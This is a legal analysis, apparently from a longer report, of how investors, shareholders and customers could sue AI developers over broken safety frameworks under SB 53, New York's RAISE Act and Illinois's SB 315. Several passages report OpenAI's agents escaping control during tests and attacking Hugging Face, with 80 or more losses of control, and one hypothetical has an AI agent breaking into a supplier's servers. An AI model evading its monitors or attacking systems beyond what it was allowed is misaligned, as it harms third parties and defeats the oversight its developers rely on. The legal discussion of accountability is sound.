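The size of the offering allows an estimate of how much a false statement about safety could cost under Section 11. Suppose the prospectus had said Anthropic was complying with its framework, but the company had skipped a required test in October. There is no evidence that either is true. Six months later, with the shares trading at $83, a newspaper reveals the breach. The shares fall 10% within a week, to $74.70, and investors sue while the shares are at that price.

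The loss is $8.30 a share, so the total would be about $9.35 billion if all 1,127,000,000 shares in the offering qualified. This is the theoretical maximum for a fall of that size, and the defences could reduce it a great deal.

The first defence is that something else caused part of the fall. The Nasdaq 100, an index of large technology companies, fell 4.4% in the week before Anthropic set its price. If the index fell as much in the week of the newspaper report, Anthropic could argue that its shares would have lost 4.4% of $83, or $3.65, without the news about the test. That would leave a loss of $4.65 a share, or about $5.24 billion in total.

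The need to trace shares could prevent even more investors from suing. In *Slack Technologies v. Pirani* (2023), the US Supreme Court held unanimously that investors can sue under Section 11 only if their shares were registered under the statement they say was misleading. Investors can usually prove this if they bought directly in the offering, or on the stock exchange while only registered shares were trading. But once employees and earlier investors start selling unregistered shares, a buyer on the exchange cannot tell which kind she has.

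On the day its offering closed, Anthropic also privately sold 313,253,007 unregistered Class N shares to business partners including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. These shares generally become ordinary Class A shares when the owner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. If all of them entered the market along with the shares from the offering, about 78% of the total would be registered. A 78% chance that an investor's shares were registered would not satisfy most courts. In *Krim v. pcOrder.com* (2005), the Fifth Circuit rejected a claim by an investor who had bought when 99.85% of the shares in the market were registered.

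If investors could trace 40% of the offering in this example, the figures would be:

| | Shares | Loss per share | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical maximum | 1,127,000,000 | $8.30 | $9.35 billion |
| After removing the market's fall | 1,127,000,000 | $4.65 | $5.24 billion |
| If investors can trace 40% of the shares | 450,800,000 | $4.65 | $2.10 billion |

Even the last total is about 2,100 times SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation. Most cases settle for much less than the investors estimate they lost, but figures this large will still lead a company's lawyers to read a prospectus very carefully.

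The timing of the breach could also reduce the total to zero. Section 11 covers statements that were false when the registration statement took effect. If Anthropic first skipped a test in January 2027, a statement from November 2026 that it was complying with its framework would have been true. Investors would then have to sue under Rule 10b-5 over a later false statement.

Investors who can sue under Section 11 might still want to use Rule 10b-5, because Section 11 damages exclude anything they paid above the offering price. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day of trading. An investor who bought at that price and still held the shares at $74.70 would have lost $36.80 per share, but could recover at most $8.30 per share under Section 11. Under Rule 10b-5, she could seek the full amount by which the false statement had inflated the price if she could prove intent.

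### Why SB 53 excludes falls in share value

Under section 22757.16 of SB 53, a fall in the value of shares or other equity is not property damage "for the purposes of this chapter". This exclusion only affects how the act defines a catastrophe, so it does not bar investors' claims.

SB 53's $1 billion threshold for property damage covers intangible property, which would include shares, but the law excludes losses in share value. Without that exclusion, a large fall in share prices might count as a catastrophe. Suppose an AI agent attacks a bank, which spends $200 million on repairs and loses $5 billion in market value. With the exclusion, the property damage is $200 million, well below the threshold.

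SB 53's rule on losses in share value applies only "for the purposes of this chapter", and a state could not abolish a federal claim anyway. Investors can therefore still recover those losses under Rule 10b-5 or Section 11.

If shareholders base a negligence suit on a violation of SB 53 itself, the developer could cite the exclusion as evidence that lawmakers did not write the act to protect investors. That would make it hard for shareholders to raise a presumption of negligence from the violation. The UCL is not a promising alternative, because a California appeals court held in *Bowen v. Ziasun Technologies* (2004) that it does not apply to securities transactions.

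### The suits so far

As of late November 2026, no investor appears to have sued a developer over its safety framework. The nonprofits that sued Anthropic and four other developers a week before Anthropic's listing did not bring a securities claim.

Investors have more often accused companies of exaggerating what their AI can do, which lawyers call AI washing. The number of AI-related securities class actions more than doubled in 2024, according to Mondaq's *Year In Review*. It also reports that judges were 30% to 50% less likely to dismiss these suits at the first stage than other securities class actions, based on cases from 2020 to 2023. The figures cover few cases, and claims about sales or product features are usually easier to link to a share price than claims about safety tests.

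Some of these suits have failed under rules that would also apply to a safety framework. Mondaq's *Not Just Copyright Litigation* describes a case in which investors accused a software company of overstating its AI features and how well they sold. A federal court in California dismissed it because the statements were either forecasts with adequate warnings or general corporate optimism. A suit by Tesla investors over the company's claims about its self-driving technology was closer to a safety dispute, but a federal judge in California dismissed their complaint in 2024.

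OpenAI's assurances that it ran its experimental tests under strict control are probably the closest parallel to the SolarWinds statement. California now says those assurances were false. OpenAI's shares did not trade publicly when its agents attacked Hugging Face, so no share price fell on the news. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* reports Altman's statement that OpenAI delayed its own offering to address safety concerns. People who buy its shares in 2027 will already know about the attack, so they could not base a claim on it alone. They would need a new false statement, for example that OpenAI had fixed the monitoring that failed.

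## Can shareholders sue directors for ignoring the framework?

Shareholders can sue directors for ignoring a safety framework, but they will usually lose unless they can show that the directors knew they were neglecting their duties. Shareholders bring a derivative suit on the company's behalf, so the company receives any money they win. If a shareholder owns $10,000 of stock in a developer worth $1 trillion and the directors' insurers pay the company $237.5 million, her part of that payment is worth about $2.40. A more realistic goal is a change in how the board works. Directors also have reason to avoid a suit that names them personally.

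Anthropic and OpenAI Group, the company that runs OpenAI's business, are headquartered in California but incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware law governs the duties their directors owe the company.

### The duty to oversee

The duty comes from *In re Caremark* (1996). Caremark, a healthcare company, had to pay about $250 million after a federal investigation into illegal payments to doctors, and shareholders sued its directors. Chancellor William Allen thought the claim was weak and approved a settlement that included no money for the company. But he wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system for learning whether the company is obeying the law.

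The Delaware Supreme Court adopted this approach in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). A bank had paid $50 million in fines and penalties because its employees failed to report suspicious transactions. Its directors still won, because they had set up a reasonable reporting system and did not know that it was failing. Shareholders can bring an oversight claim, often called a Caremark claim, in either of two forms:

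1. the directors made no good-faith effort to set up any system for monitoring and reporting;
2. the directors had a system but consciously failed to use it, for example by ignoring warnings of illegal conduct.

Both forms require bad faith, which here means the directors knew they were not doing their job. Directors are not liable for carelessness, and usually not even for gross carelessness.

Few of these claims got past the first stage until *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Managers had received several reports of contamination, but the board had no food safety committee and no regular process for hearing about food safety problems. The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit proceed. The court reasoned that because Blue Bell made only ice cream, food safety was "mission critical", and the directors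 could not leave it entirely to managers.

A company that sells little except access to its AI models is in much the same position as Blue Bell. If its models are unsafe, it has little other business to fall back on. Alphabet's directors could more plausibly argue that AI safety is one risk among many.

### Why SolarWinds' directors won

Shareholders of SolarWinds, the software company whose updates hackers had infected with malicious code, sued its directors as well as the company. The Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the suit against the directors in *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2022), and the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the dismissal in 2023.

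The board had not been diligent. According to the complaint, the full board never discussed cybersecurity in the 26 months between the company's stock market listing and its discovery of the attack. One committee heard a briefing on it in February 2019 and apparently planned another discussion, which did not take place. An outsider warned the company's technology staff about the password "solarwinds123", but the complaint did not allege that anyone told the directors.

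Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock dismissed the suit for three reasons. The shareholders had not credibly alleged that SolarWinds broke any law. The board had at least a minimal reporting system, because two functioning committees were responsible for cybersecurity. And the directors had not ignored any warning serious enough to suggest bad faith.

The first reason matters most here. The shareholders had cited SEC guidance and a New York Stock Exchange guide, but the SEC's guidance was about disclosure and the exchange's guide was not binding. Neither specified how SolarWinds should protect its systems. The judge wrote that "absent statutory or regulatory obligations", how much a company spends on preventing crime is a matter of business risk, which directors are supposed to weigh for themselves. No Delaware court had held directors liable solely for failing to monitor business risk, although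 he could imagine a court doing so in an extreme case.

### How SB 53 could change the result

SB 53 creates the kind of legal obligation that was missing in *Bingle*. Suppose a large developer promises in its framework that every employee with access to its model weights will use a hardware security key, then lets dozens of them use weak passwords. Before 2026 this would have been only poor security, but now it also violates California law. Directors have to make a good-faith effort to monitor whether their company obeys the law.

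A JD Supra commentary drew a similar lesson from the SolarWinds case, advising directors to oversee compliance with any cybersecurity regulations that apply to their companies.

Directors have faced shareholder claims for ignoring rules even when the company wrote those rules itself. In *In re Clovis Oncology* (2019), a drug company was testing a cancer treatment under a clinical trial protocol that federal regulations required it to follow. Shareholders alleged that managers reported better results than the protocol allowed, and that the board ignored repeated signs of this. The Delaware Court of Chancery let the claim proceed. An AI framework has much the same legal position as that protocol, because the company chooses the rules and the law then requires it to follow them.

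In a related claim, shareholders accused Facebook's directors of letting the company violate a federal order on protecting users' privacy that it had agreed to in 2012. The directors settled for $190 million in 2025, after the trial had begun.

SB 53 may help shareholders overcome a second weakness of the SolarWinds suit. The judge doubted that a crime by outsiders was closely enough connected to anything the board had done, since the company was the victim. A developer that skips a promised test before releasing a model has itself broken the law, even if a criminal later misuses the model. If the developer's own AI agents attack another company, it would also struggle to argue that it was the victim.

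The shareholders would still have to prove bad faith. SB 53 affects only the first of the judge's three reasons, so a developer's directors could win on the same facts as SolarWinds' directors did. But the quarterly safety reports that the act requires would make it hard for directors to claim ignorance. A director who received four reports about a missing test and never asked about it would be at serious risk of losing.

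### What the directors would say

The directors could begin with the size of SB 53's penalty, since a board cannot watch every rule that carries a small fine.

A small fine is a fair reason for a board to spend little time on minor breaches, but it does not excuse directors who knowingly let the company break the law. In *In re Massey Energy* (2011), shareholders sued after a coal mine explosion killed 29 workers, alleging that the company had treated safety violations and fines as a cost of doing business. The Delaware Court of Chancery thought the claim was likely to survive a motion to dismiss, and said that directors are disloyal if they knowingly have the company pursue profit by breaking the law. A safety failure could also cost the company far more than the fine.

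Flexible wording in the framework gives directors a better defence. OpenAI, for example, defended its release of GPT-5.3-Codex with one reading of an ambiguous passage in its framework. Directors who rely on such a reading in good faith, perhaps after asking a lawyer, do not knowingly break the law, even if a court later rejects that reading. The company could then owe a penalty under SB 53 without its directors being liable.

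If a promised test no longer makes sense, the board can also approve a new version of the framework for the company to publish. Shareholders could not easily call that bad faith. They would have a much better case if the board left the old promise in place knowing that the company had stopped running the test.

The breach must also have contributed to the company's loss, which rules out most claims over late paperwork. The argument from SB 53 therefore seems sound when directors knew the company was breaking a clear and important promise, but it will be of little use against a board that misjudged a vague promise.

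### Boeing

The shareholders' suit against Boeing's directors is the best example of a safety claim that survived a motion to dismiss. Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed, a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killing 346 people. Flight control software that relied on a single sensor had repeatedly pushed the planes' noses down.

In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021), Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn let both forms of the oversight claim proceed against the directors. According to A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Upholds Alleged Safety-Related Caremark Claims* (2021), the shareholders had adequately alleged that the board had no reporting system of its own for aircraft safety and did not respond properly to red flags, including media reports about the crashes. No committee was responsible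 for safety, and the board did not regularly discuss it. The complaint alleged that the directors treated the first crash largely as a public relations problem and left the plane in service.

The directors' public statements hurt their case. After the crashes, the lead director described in interviews how closely the board had supervised safety. The complaint alleged that the board had not done what he described, and the judge took this as a sign that the directors knew what they should have been doing. A framework could be used against a developer's directors in the same way. If it says that the board reviews test results before each release, and the minutes show no such review, the shareholders have evidence of what the directors knew, in addition to a violation of SB 53.

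Boeing's directors settled for $237.5 million, according to JD Supra. Insurers paid, and Boeing agreed to appoint a director with aviation safety experience. The claims against Boeing's officers had already failed, as Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* notes.

Anthropic's directors have done more to oversee safety than Boeing's had. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that the board has a safety and risk committee, whose two members in October were the chief executive of Novartis and a former White House official. A committee that existed only on paper would not protect the directors. If Anthropic's committee meets and reads reports, a claim that the directors had no oversight system at all would probably fail, and shareholders would need to show that the committee ignored a warning.

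### Public benefit corporations

Anthropic and OpenAI Group are public benefit corporations, a type of company that Delaware created in 2013. Directors of an ordinary company act for its shareholders, but directors of a public benefit corporation must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's stated benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity gains from it in the long term.

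Under Delaware's statute, directors owe no duty to anyone merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit, and only shareholders can enforce the duty to balance. A family harmed by a model, or a nonprofit worried about the next one, would have to buy shares first to enforce it. The law also doesn't require an independent audit of whether the company pursues its mission, according to CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* (2026).

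The shareholders also need a minimum holding, which a group can reach together. The minimum is 2% of the shares in a private company, and 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less, in a listed one. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) put Anthropic's value at about $1.1 trillion at its offer price of $83. Since 2% would be about $22 billion, the $2 million limit applies, and 24,097 shares would be enough at that price. A pension fund could easily meet the minimum, as could 200 people with $10,000 of shares each.

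OpenAI Group is still private, so only the 2% rule applies. If the company were worth $1 trillion, a plaintiff would need $20 billion in shares. Few investors have that much, and those who do probably did not invest to slow the company down. If OpenAI lists its shares in 2027, the minimum will fall to $2 million.

The duty to balance is weaker than the duty to oversee in some respects:

| | Oversight claim | Claim that directors failed to balance |
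|---|---|---|
| Minimum holding in Delaware | None | 2%, or $2 million in a listed company if that is less |
| What the shareholder must show | Directors knowingly neglected their duty to monitor | The decision was uninformed, conflicted or one that no sensible person would approve |
| Damages from directors | Possible | Unlikely unless they had a conflict of interest |

Suppose Anthropic's directors discuss a promised safeguard for two hours, hear from the safety team and decide to release a model without it. They have probably satisfied the duty to balance, because they made an informed decision and considered everyone's interests. But if they knew the release would violate the framework and therefore SB 53, they could still be liable for knowingly breaking the law.

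On safety and security issues, OpenAI Group's stricter charter requires directors to consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' interests, according to CNA. So a director could not defend a rushed release by pointing to the revenue it would bring. A shareholder who could prove that directors rushed a release for revenue would have a stronger case than one at Anthropic, whose board may take profit into account.

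Both companies also have a guardian that can act without going to court. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can remove the Anthropic directors it elects, and OpenAI's nonprofit parent can replace the directors of OpenAI Group. These powers are probably a more practical way to enforce the mission than a lawsuit, but only if the guardians are willing to use them. Fortune (2026) describes a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School that compares such arrangements with the one at Ben & Jerry's, where an independent board fought for years with the company's owner, Unilever. Fried argues that OpenAI's change to a public benefit corporation did not solve the underlying problem.

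### Getting past the board

A legal claim against directors for ignoring the framework belongs to the company, and the board normally decides whether to pursue it. A shareholder must either ask the board to sue, which lawyers call making a demand, or show that asking would be futile. Few boards agree to sue their own members, and courts usually respect a refusal, so most plaintiffs try to show futility. They must do so with specific facts before they can question witnesses.

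Demand is futile if at least half of the current directors could not judge it fairly, for example because they face a substantial likelihood of liability. Anthropic's board has seven seats, so a shareholder would have to disqualify four directors. The trust elects four, according to The Tech Portal. Even if the shareholder disqualified the other three, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, she would still have to disqualify one of the directors the trust elected.

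Liability waivers are the next barrier. Delaware lets a company state in its charter that directors will not pay damages for carelessness, and nearly every large company does. A waiver cannot cover bad faith or knowing violations of law, so shareholders have to prove one or the other. Executives have less protection. Since 2022 a company can waive its officers' liability in some suits, but not in derivative ones. A chief executive who was grossly careless in cancelling a test could therefore owe the company damages, but the shareholder would still have to show that the board could not decide fairly whether to sue.

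The plaintiff must also have owned shares when the wrong occurred. Someone who first bought Anthropic stock in November 2026 cannot bring a derivative suit over a test the company skipped in September. People who buy OpenAI shares at a future listing could not sue its directors over the attack on Hugging Face, although employees and investors who held stock in July could.

Delaware made derivative suits harder in March 2025. If a listed company's board has found that a director is independent under stock exchange rules, courts now presume that the director is disinterested in transactions he is not a party to. This change mainly concerned deals with controlling shareholders, so it may have little effect on a claim that directors ignored safety warnings. The same law also narrowed the internal records that shareholders can inspect before they sue, which is a more serious problem for oversight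 claims.

Texas goes further than this by letting listed companies, since May 2025, set a minimum stake of up to 3% of the stock for shareholders who want to bring a derivative suit. SpaceX moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024. The Tech Portal put its value at about $1.77 trillion at its offering in June, so if the company set the maximum threshold, a shareholder or group would need about $53 billion in stock to sue. At Texas companies that adopt such a threshold, directors are also liable only for serious wrongs such as fraud or a knowing violation of law. A deliberate breach of SB 53 could qualify, but almost nobody would own enough stock to sue over it.

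### Suits over AI so far

Delaware courts had not ruled on any oversight claim about AI risk by May 2026, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). A derivative suit in a California federal court accuses Alphabet's board of ignoring red flags on a different subject. *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* (Eslinger, 2026) reports the shareholder's claim that Google misled the public and unlawfully trained its models on creative works, images and recordings of people's voices. The loss to the company is the cost of the lawsuits that followed. Unlike SolarWinds' shareholders, the plaintiff can point to copyright and biometric privacy laws that the company allegedly broke.

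The attack on Hugging Face would test the duty to oversee AI safety more directly. An OpenAI shareholder would need to learn how many of the company's 80 or more reported losses of control came before the attack, and whether anyone told the directors. If the directors heard about a dozen escapes and let the same tests continue unchanged, the claim would resemble the one against Boeing's board. If the reports stopped with the researchers, the directors would say they weren't told, as SolarWinds' directors said about the password, and they would probably win unless they had no system for receiving such reports.

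## Do these routes work in New York and Illinois?

Customers in New York and Illinois can sue a developer that deceived them about its safety practices, and injured people can sue for negligence. California probably also lets a customer sue just because the developer broke its framework, if she lost money as a result, but New York and Illinois are unlikely to allow this. Investor and shareholder suits vary less with the plaintiff's location, because they depend on federal law and the law of the state where the company is incorporated.

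New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 do not take effect until 1 January 2027, and Illinois's framework duty starts a year after that. But both states' general consumer and negligence laws already apply, and a plaintiff can sue under them over false statements in a framework that a developer published to comply with California law.

### Suing for deception in New York

Section 349 of New York's General Business Law forbids deceptive business practices, and section 350 forbids false advertising. The New York State Senate's *Deceptive acts and practices unlawful* (2025) lets a person injured by deception recover actual damages or $50, whichever is greater. The minimum for false advertising is $500, according to the New York State Senate's *Construction*. If the company acted knowingly, judges can triple the actual damages, up to $1,000 under section 349 and $10,000 under section 350.

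Since 17 February 2026, section 349 has also covered unfair and abusive practices, but only the attorney general can sue over those. The private right of action "remains limited to consumer-oriented deceptive acts and practices", according to the sponsor's memorandum (quoted in Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026). On 27 March 2026, Governor Hochul signed an amendment confirming this limit (Hinshaw, *Governor Hochul Signs Chapter Amendment to the New York FAIR Business Practices*, 2026). If a developer promises only "appropriate safeguards" and then uses almost none, a New Yorker would therefore have to show that this was deceptive, while a Californian could argue that it was unfair.

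New York's law is less strict about reliance. In *Stutman v. Chemical Bank*, borrowers complained about a $275 fee that they said the bank had led them not to expect. New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, said that they had to show the deception caused their loss, but did not have to prove that they had relied on it. They lost because the bank had not misled them. A subscriber who never came across a developer's promise will still struggle to show that it caused her a loss.

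The customer also doesn't have to prove that the developer intended to deceive her. The RAISE Act exempts false statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but section 349 has no such exception. The developer might argue that the RAISE Act should prevail because it is newer and more specific. The customer could answer that section 349 applies to deceptive practices "whether or not subject to any other law of this state".

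Some business customers can sue too. In *Himmelstein, McConnell, Gribben, Donoghue & Joseph, LLP v Matthew Bender & Co*, a law firm and others sued the publisher of a book of housing laws, alleging that the book was incomplete. New York's Court of Appeals accepted that section 349 could cover a product sold to lawyers, but dismissed the claim because the publisher had disclaimed any promise of accuracy. Courts usually exclude disputes over privately negotiated contracts from section 349, so a small firm on a standard subscription has a better chance than a bank that negotiated its own terms.

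### Why a breach of the RAISE Act is not enough

The main obstacle to borrowing is the New York Court of Appeals' decision in *Schlessinger v Valspar Corp* (2013). Two women bought furniture from a department store, along with five-year protection plans run by Valspar. If the store closed, Valspar could refund a plan's price instead of repairing the furniture. The store closed, and Valspar offered one of the women her $100 back. The court assumed that the refund term violated section 395-a of the General Business Law, which bars companies from ending maintenance agreements early.

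Section 395-a gives customers no right to sue, so the women relied on section 349. They argued that Valspar had acted deceptively by including an illegal term, because this implied that the term was valid. The court rejected this argument because section 349 covers conduct that tends to mislead consumers, not "everyone who acts unlawfully, and does not admit the transgression". Even Judge Smith, who dissented on the women's contract claim, agreed that they could not sue over a violation of section 395-a by calling it deception.

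In *City of New York v. Smokes-Spirits.com* (2009), a case about cigarette sales, New York's highest court held that the city could not base a public nuisance claim on a public health statute that neither the city nor private parties could enforce. California's rule is almost the reverse, as *Stop Youth Addiction*, another cigarette case, showed.

New York judges have an additional reason to refuse because the RAISE Act expressly creates no private right of action. Lawmakers can also link a statute to section 349 when they want to. New York State Senate's *Enforcement* shows that any violation of article 39-A of the General Business Law is automatically unlawful under sections 349 and 350, but the RAISE Act has no such provision.

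But *Schlessinger* leaves room for a claim about conduct that is deceptive in itself. The court distinguished earlier cases in which gift card sellers had printed restrictions in illegally small type. Small type can mislead a customer whether or not a statute forbids it, so those customers could sue under section 349.

This exception should cover many cases in which a developer breaks its framework. A framework describes how a developer tests its models, whereas Valspar's illegal term contained no false statement about what the company did. If a developer says that outsiders test every model and they don't, the statement is misleading regardless of the RAISE Act. The customer's lawyer should therefore present the framework as a false claim to the public and mention the act as little as possible.

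Omissions are harder to sue over. In *Kerusa v. W10Z/515 Real Estate* (2009), the buyer of a condominium accused the seller of fraud for leaving information out of documents required by the Martin Act, New York's securities fraud statute. The Court of Appeals dismissed the claim because only the statute and its regulations required the seller to disclose the information. If a developer in 2027 leaves an alarming test result out of its transparency report but says nothing misleading, a New York customer probably has no claim, even though the omission violates the RAISE Act.

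### The customer's loss in New York

New York requires more than California, where a customer can sue if she would not have bought the product without the false claim. In *Small v. Lorillard Tobacco* (1999), smokers accused cigarette companies of hiding that nicotine is addictive. According to the opinion on CounselStack, they wanted only their money back for cigarettes they would otherwise not have bought. The Court of Appeals held that these purchases alone were not an injury, because the smokers did not claim that the deception had raised the price or harmed their health. An intermediate court had already rejected their argument that "the deception is the injury", according to FindLaw.

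A company can also break a promise to a customer without causing an injury that New York recognises. Internet Library's *Timothy P. Smith, et al. v. Chase Manhattan Bank, USA, N.A* describes a 2002 appeal by customers whose bank had allegedly sold their names, addresses and telephone numbers after promising not to. They lost under section 349 because they had suffered no actual injury. A subscriber who is upset that a developer skipped a test is in much the same position.

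She can avoid this problem by claiming that she overpaid. If the developer charged more because customers believed its model had passed outside tests, she lost the difference. Federal courts have accepted this theory under section 349, but she needs evidence, such as a customer survey, that the promise raised the price.

### Consumer fraud in Illinois

The Illinois Consumer Fraud and Deceptive Business Practices Act forbids both deceptive and unfair practices, and anyone who suffers actual damage can sue over either. Illinois customers can therefore use an unfairness argument that private plaintiffs in New York cannot.

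The act also lists other statutes whose knowing violation automatically counts as consumer fraud, but SB 315 is not on the list. Lawmakers clearly thought about related statutes, since the enacted text from the Illinois General Assembly amends the Freedom of Information Act and the Whistleblower Act, but not the Consumer Fraud Act. By contrast, SB 3180, another bill in the same legislature, would make violations of its terms unlawful under the Consumer Fraud Act and let users sue for $1,000 or $5,000, according to the Illinois General Assembly.

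A customer could still cite a breach of SB 315 as evidence of unfairness. In *Robinson v. Toyota Motor Credit* (2002), the Illinois Supreme Court said judges should consider whether a practice offends public policy, whether it is oppressive or unethical, and whether it substantially injures consumers. A law requiring developers to follow their frameworks is reasonable evidence of public policy.

The developer would cite *Laughlin v. Evanston Hospital* (1990), a suit alleging that a hospital charged some payers less than others. The Illinois Supreme Court refused to let the plaintiffs use the Consumer Fraud Act for a pricing claim that lawmakers had left out of the state's antitrust law. SB 315's clause on private suits strengthens the developer's argument. The customer's best answer is that SB 315 preserves existing remedies and that she still has to prove unfairness and her own loss. If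 her claim is based only on the breach of SB 315, the developer probably has the better case.

Deception is a safer basis, though Illinois is strict about it. In *Avery v. State Farm* (2005), the Illinois Supreme Court threw out an award of more than $1 billion to drivers whose insurer had paid for cheaper replacement parts. It held that breaking a contractual promise is not by itself consumer fraud. The same reasoning should apply to a framework, so a customer would need to show that the promise was already false when she relied on it. She must also show that the statement actually deceived her, which New York does not require.

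She must also have lost money. In *Camasta v. Jos. A. Bank Clothiers* (2014), a man said a shop had used a fake sale to lure him into buying six shirts. The federal appeals court that covers Illinois upheld the dismissal of his suit because he had not shown that he paid more than the shirts were worth.

SB 315's framework duty starts in 2028, but its ban on misleading statements about complying with a framework has no such delay. A developer that falsely claims to follow its California framework could therefore violate Illinois law in 2027, before Illinois requires it to have one. The penalty for breaking a framework also has no separate start date, although a court would probably not enforce it before the duty to comply begins.

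### Negligence and the developer's own rules

In the earlier example, a worker was hurt by chlorine gas at a water treatment plant because a developer left out a promised filter. In Illinois, violating a statute designed to protect life or property is prima facie evidence of negligence. If leaving out the filter violated such a statute, the violation would be enough for a jury to find the developer careless, unless the developer showed that it acted reasonably in the circumstances.

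The lack of a private right of action should not prevent the worker from using this rule. In *Abbasi v. Paraskevoulakos* (1999), a child allegedly suffered lead poisoning from paint in a rented home. The Illinois Supreme Court declined to infer a private right of action from the state's lead poisoning statute, partly because the child could sue for negligence and use the violation as evidence. This precedent helps the worker, although the lead statute had no clause as explicit as SB 315's. She would still have to persuade the court that an act about catastrophes protects a single injured person, as she would in California. The filter would also have to be missing after the framework duty starts in 2028.

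New York's rule is, in theory, stronger for plaintiffs. Violating a state statute that imposes a specific duty is negligence in itself, so the plaintiff has to prove only that the violation caused her injury. But the developer would argue, and could well succeed in arguing, that a claim based on the RAISE Act alone is the kind of backdoor private suit that *Kerusa* forbids.

An ordinary negligence claim should survive, because the worker could have sued over the missing filter even if the RAISE Act had never passed. In *Assured Guar. (UK) Ltd. v J.P. Morgan Inv. Mgt. Inc* (2011), a company that had guaranteed an investment portfolio sued the portfolio's manager for gross negligence. The manager argued that the Martin Act displaced the claim, but the New York Court of Appeals disagreed because the claim did not depend entirely on the act. Simpson Thacher (2011) quotes the court's test, which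 bars a claim only if it "would not exist but for the statute".

An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act would have helped a plaintiff more. It banned deploying models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The final version has no such ban.

The three states also treat a company's own rules differently:

- California admits them as evidence of reasonable care under *Dillenbeck*.
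- New York excludes a rule that demands more than reasonable care. In *Gilson v. Metropolitan Opera* (2005), a man returning to his seat in the dark fell on another operagoer. The Court of Appeals held that she could not use the opera house's stricter seating rules to prove negligence.
- Illinois admitted a hospital's bylaws in *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), after a student lost his leg because of a badly managed cast. The bylaws helped the jury decide what was feasible and what the hospital should have known, but did not settle the standard of care. The same court held in *Rhodes v. Illinois Central Gulf Railroad* (1996) that internal rules do not usually create a duty where the law imposes none.

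A New York developer will therefore argue that its framework promised more than reasonable care. The New York State Legislature calls publishing and using frameworks "an industry best practice" in the findings of the bill that rewrote the RAISE Act. This finding helps the worker show that careful developers have frameworks, but it does not prove that they all install the filter. The developer could also reply that a best practice, by definition, exceeds ordinary care.

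### One skipped test in three states

Suppose that in March 2028, when all three acts are fully in force, a developer starts selling a model. Its framework and its sales page both promise that outside experts test whether each model can help with biological weapons. The developer has already decided to skip the test. One customer in each state reads the promise, pays $20 a month for six months, and then learns from a newspaper that the test was skipped. The model works well and nobody is hurt. An expert estimates that the false promise accounted for 10% of the price, so each customer overpaid by $12.

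| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can she sue over the breach itself? | Probably | Almost certainly not | Probably not, but it may help show unfairness |
| Can she sue over the false promise? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is it enough that she would not have subscribed? | Yes, for standing | No, she must show another injury, such as overpaying | Probably not |
| Likely payment | $12 | $500 | $12 |
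| Can she sue for negligence? | No | No | No |

New York's $500 minimum for damages makes it the most attractive state for a customer who can prove she overpaid. If 5,000 New Yorkers were in her position, their actual losses would total $60,000, but their minimum damages would total $2.5 million. New York's procedural rules generally prevent class actions for statutory minimum damages in state court, but federal courts allow them under the US Supreme Court's decision in *Shady Grove v. Allstate* (2010).

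*Montera v. Premier Nutrition* (2024) shows how far statutory minimum damages can exceed actual losses. A jury found that a company had deceived New Yorkers about a drink sold for joint pain, and put their actual losses at about $1.5 million. The combined minimums under sections 349 and 350, at $550 per bottle or pack sold, would have come to about $91 million. The trial judge awarded $8.3 million, and the Ninth Circuit told him to reconsider the amount.

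If the developer had instead sold the model in November 2026, the New York and Illinois customers could still sue over the false promise, because those claims do not depend on the frontier acts. The Illinois customer could not cite SB 315 as evidence of public policy, but the California customer could still rely on SB 53.

Customers in other states might try to use California law because several large developers are based there. California courts can apply the Unfair Competition Law to residents of other states when the wrongful conduct took place in California, and some subscription contracts specify California law. But in *Mazza v. American Honda* (2012), the Ninth Circuit rejected a nationwide class action under California's consumer laws because each buyer's state had an interest in applying its own law. A New Yorker who wants to base an Unfair Competition Law claim on a breach of SB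 53 might therefore do better suing individually, though she could recover only $12.

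## How can a private plaintiff find out that a framework was broken?

A private plaintiff usually has to start with what the developer has published, what an insider reveals, or what the victim of an attack can see in its own records. Courts can make a company hand over internal documents, a process called discovery, but normally only after someone has sued. In some suits the company does not have to hand them over until a judge has refused to dismiss the case, and the plaintiff may need those documents to avoid dismissal.

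Suppose a developer promises in its framework that outside experts will test how well each new model can carry out cyberattacks. The developer skips the test for one model, and an agent running on that model breaks into a medical supplier's servers. The supplier can see the damage, but only people at the developer know about the skipped test.

### How much a plaintiff must know before suing

California's state courts are fairly lenient and let a plaintiff allege facts "on information and belief", meaning it has some reason to think they are true but no direct knowledge. The California Attorney General's Office uses this phrase in its complaint against OpenAI, although it could subpoena the company before suing and a private plaintiff could not. The supplier could therefore allege that the developer released the model without proper testing, and quote the promise in the framework.

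Federal courts require more facts in the complaint. Under *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009), there must be enough to make the claim plausible. A supplier that claims the developer deceived it must also state who made the false statement, when, and why it was false. In *Kearns v. Ford Motor* (2009), the Ninth Circuit applied this stricter rule to fraud claims under California's consumer laws. Investors and shareholders who sue directors also need detailed facts about what particular people knew.

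### What the developer publishes

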